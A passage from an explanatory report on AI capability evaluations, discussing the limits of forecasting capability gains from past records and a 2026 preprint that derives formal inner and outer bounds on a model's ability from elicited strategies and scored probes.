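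The argument is weakest in assuming that past cases are comparable. A new kind of scaffold could produce a gain unlike any in the records, as Project Naptime's did. Evaluators also need enough past cases. Barnett and Thiergart point out that forecasts for future models had no such track record in 2024, and that there may not be many generations of models left in which to build one. Hobbhahn thinks that evaluators can improve by checking how wrong their past predictions were, and that evaluations should be only one of several layers of protection. If the records showed no regular pattern, evaluators would have reason to be more cautious.

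### A proposed formal limit

*LLM Capability Limits*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, claims to give mathematical lower and upper bounds on a system's ability. It represents what the system can do within a budget as a set of decision rules, each of which specifies how the system responds to every task. The strategies that testers have elicited give an inner limit, because the system can do at least that well. Probes, which are tasks with their own scoring rules, give an outer limit by excluding all decision rules that would score better on them than the system can. The system's best performance on a new task must then lie between the two limits.

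The mathematics doesn't remove the need for good elicitation. To calculate the outer limit, testers must already know that the strategy they found for each probe is within some distance ε of the best possible one. Expressed as scores, the bound for a single probe is

M ≤ E + ε + τ,

where τ allows for sampling error. With m probes, N fresh tasks for each probe and a permitted chance α that any of the bounds is wrong,

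τ = √(ln(2m/α) / 2N).

For 1,000 probes and α = 5%, τ is 2.3 percentage points with 10,000 tasks per probe and 0.23 points with a million. Adding tasks never reduces ε, which is the elicitation gap, and the theorem takes its value as given. The paper adds a way to extend bounds from tasks that testers have probed to new combinations and scorings of the same tasks.

Even this requires an impractical number of probes. For ten questions with two possible answers each, the paper's formula gives about 10^24 probes as enough to guarantee that the outer limit is accurate to within 10 percentage points for every possible scoring rule. Fewer may be enough, but the paper also proves that the number needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of questions.

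For open-ended use, where the same task practically never comes up twice, another theorem in the paper weighs against such a bound. It applies to systems that choose between two actions, when testers try to reconstruct a system's behaviour from a finite number of probes. In the worst case, the average error stays at 1/2, the same as with no probes. The worst case includes systems whose behaviour on one task is unrelated to their behaviour on even the most similar tasks. Real models are more regular than that, but experiments are needed to find out how much more, and a bound for open-ended use depends on the answer.
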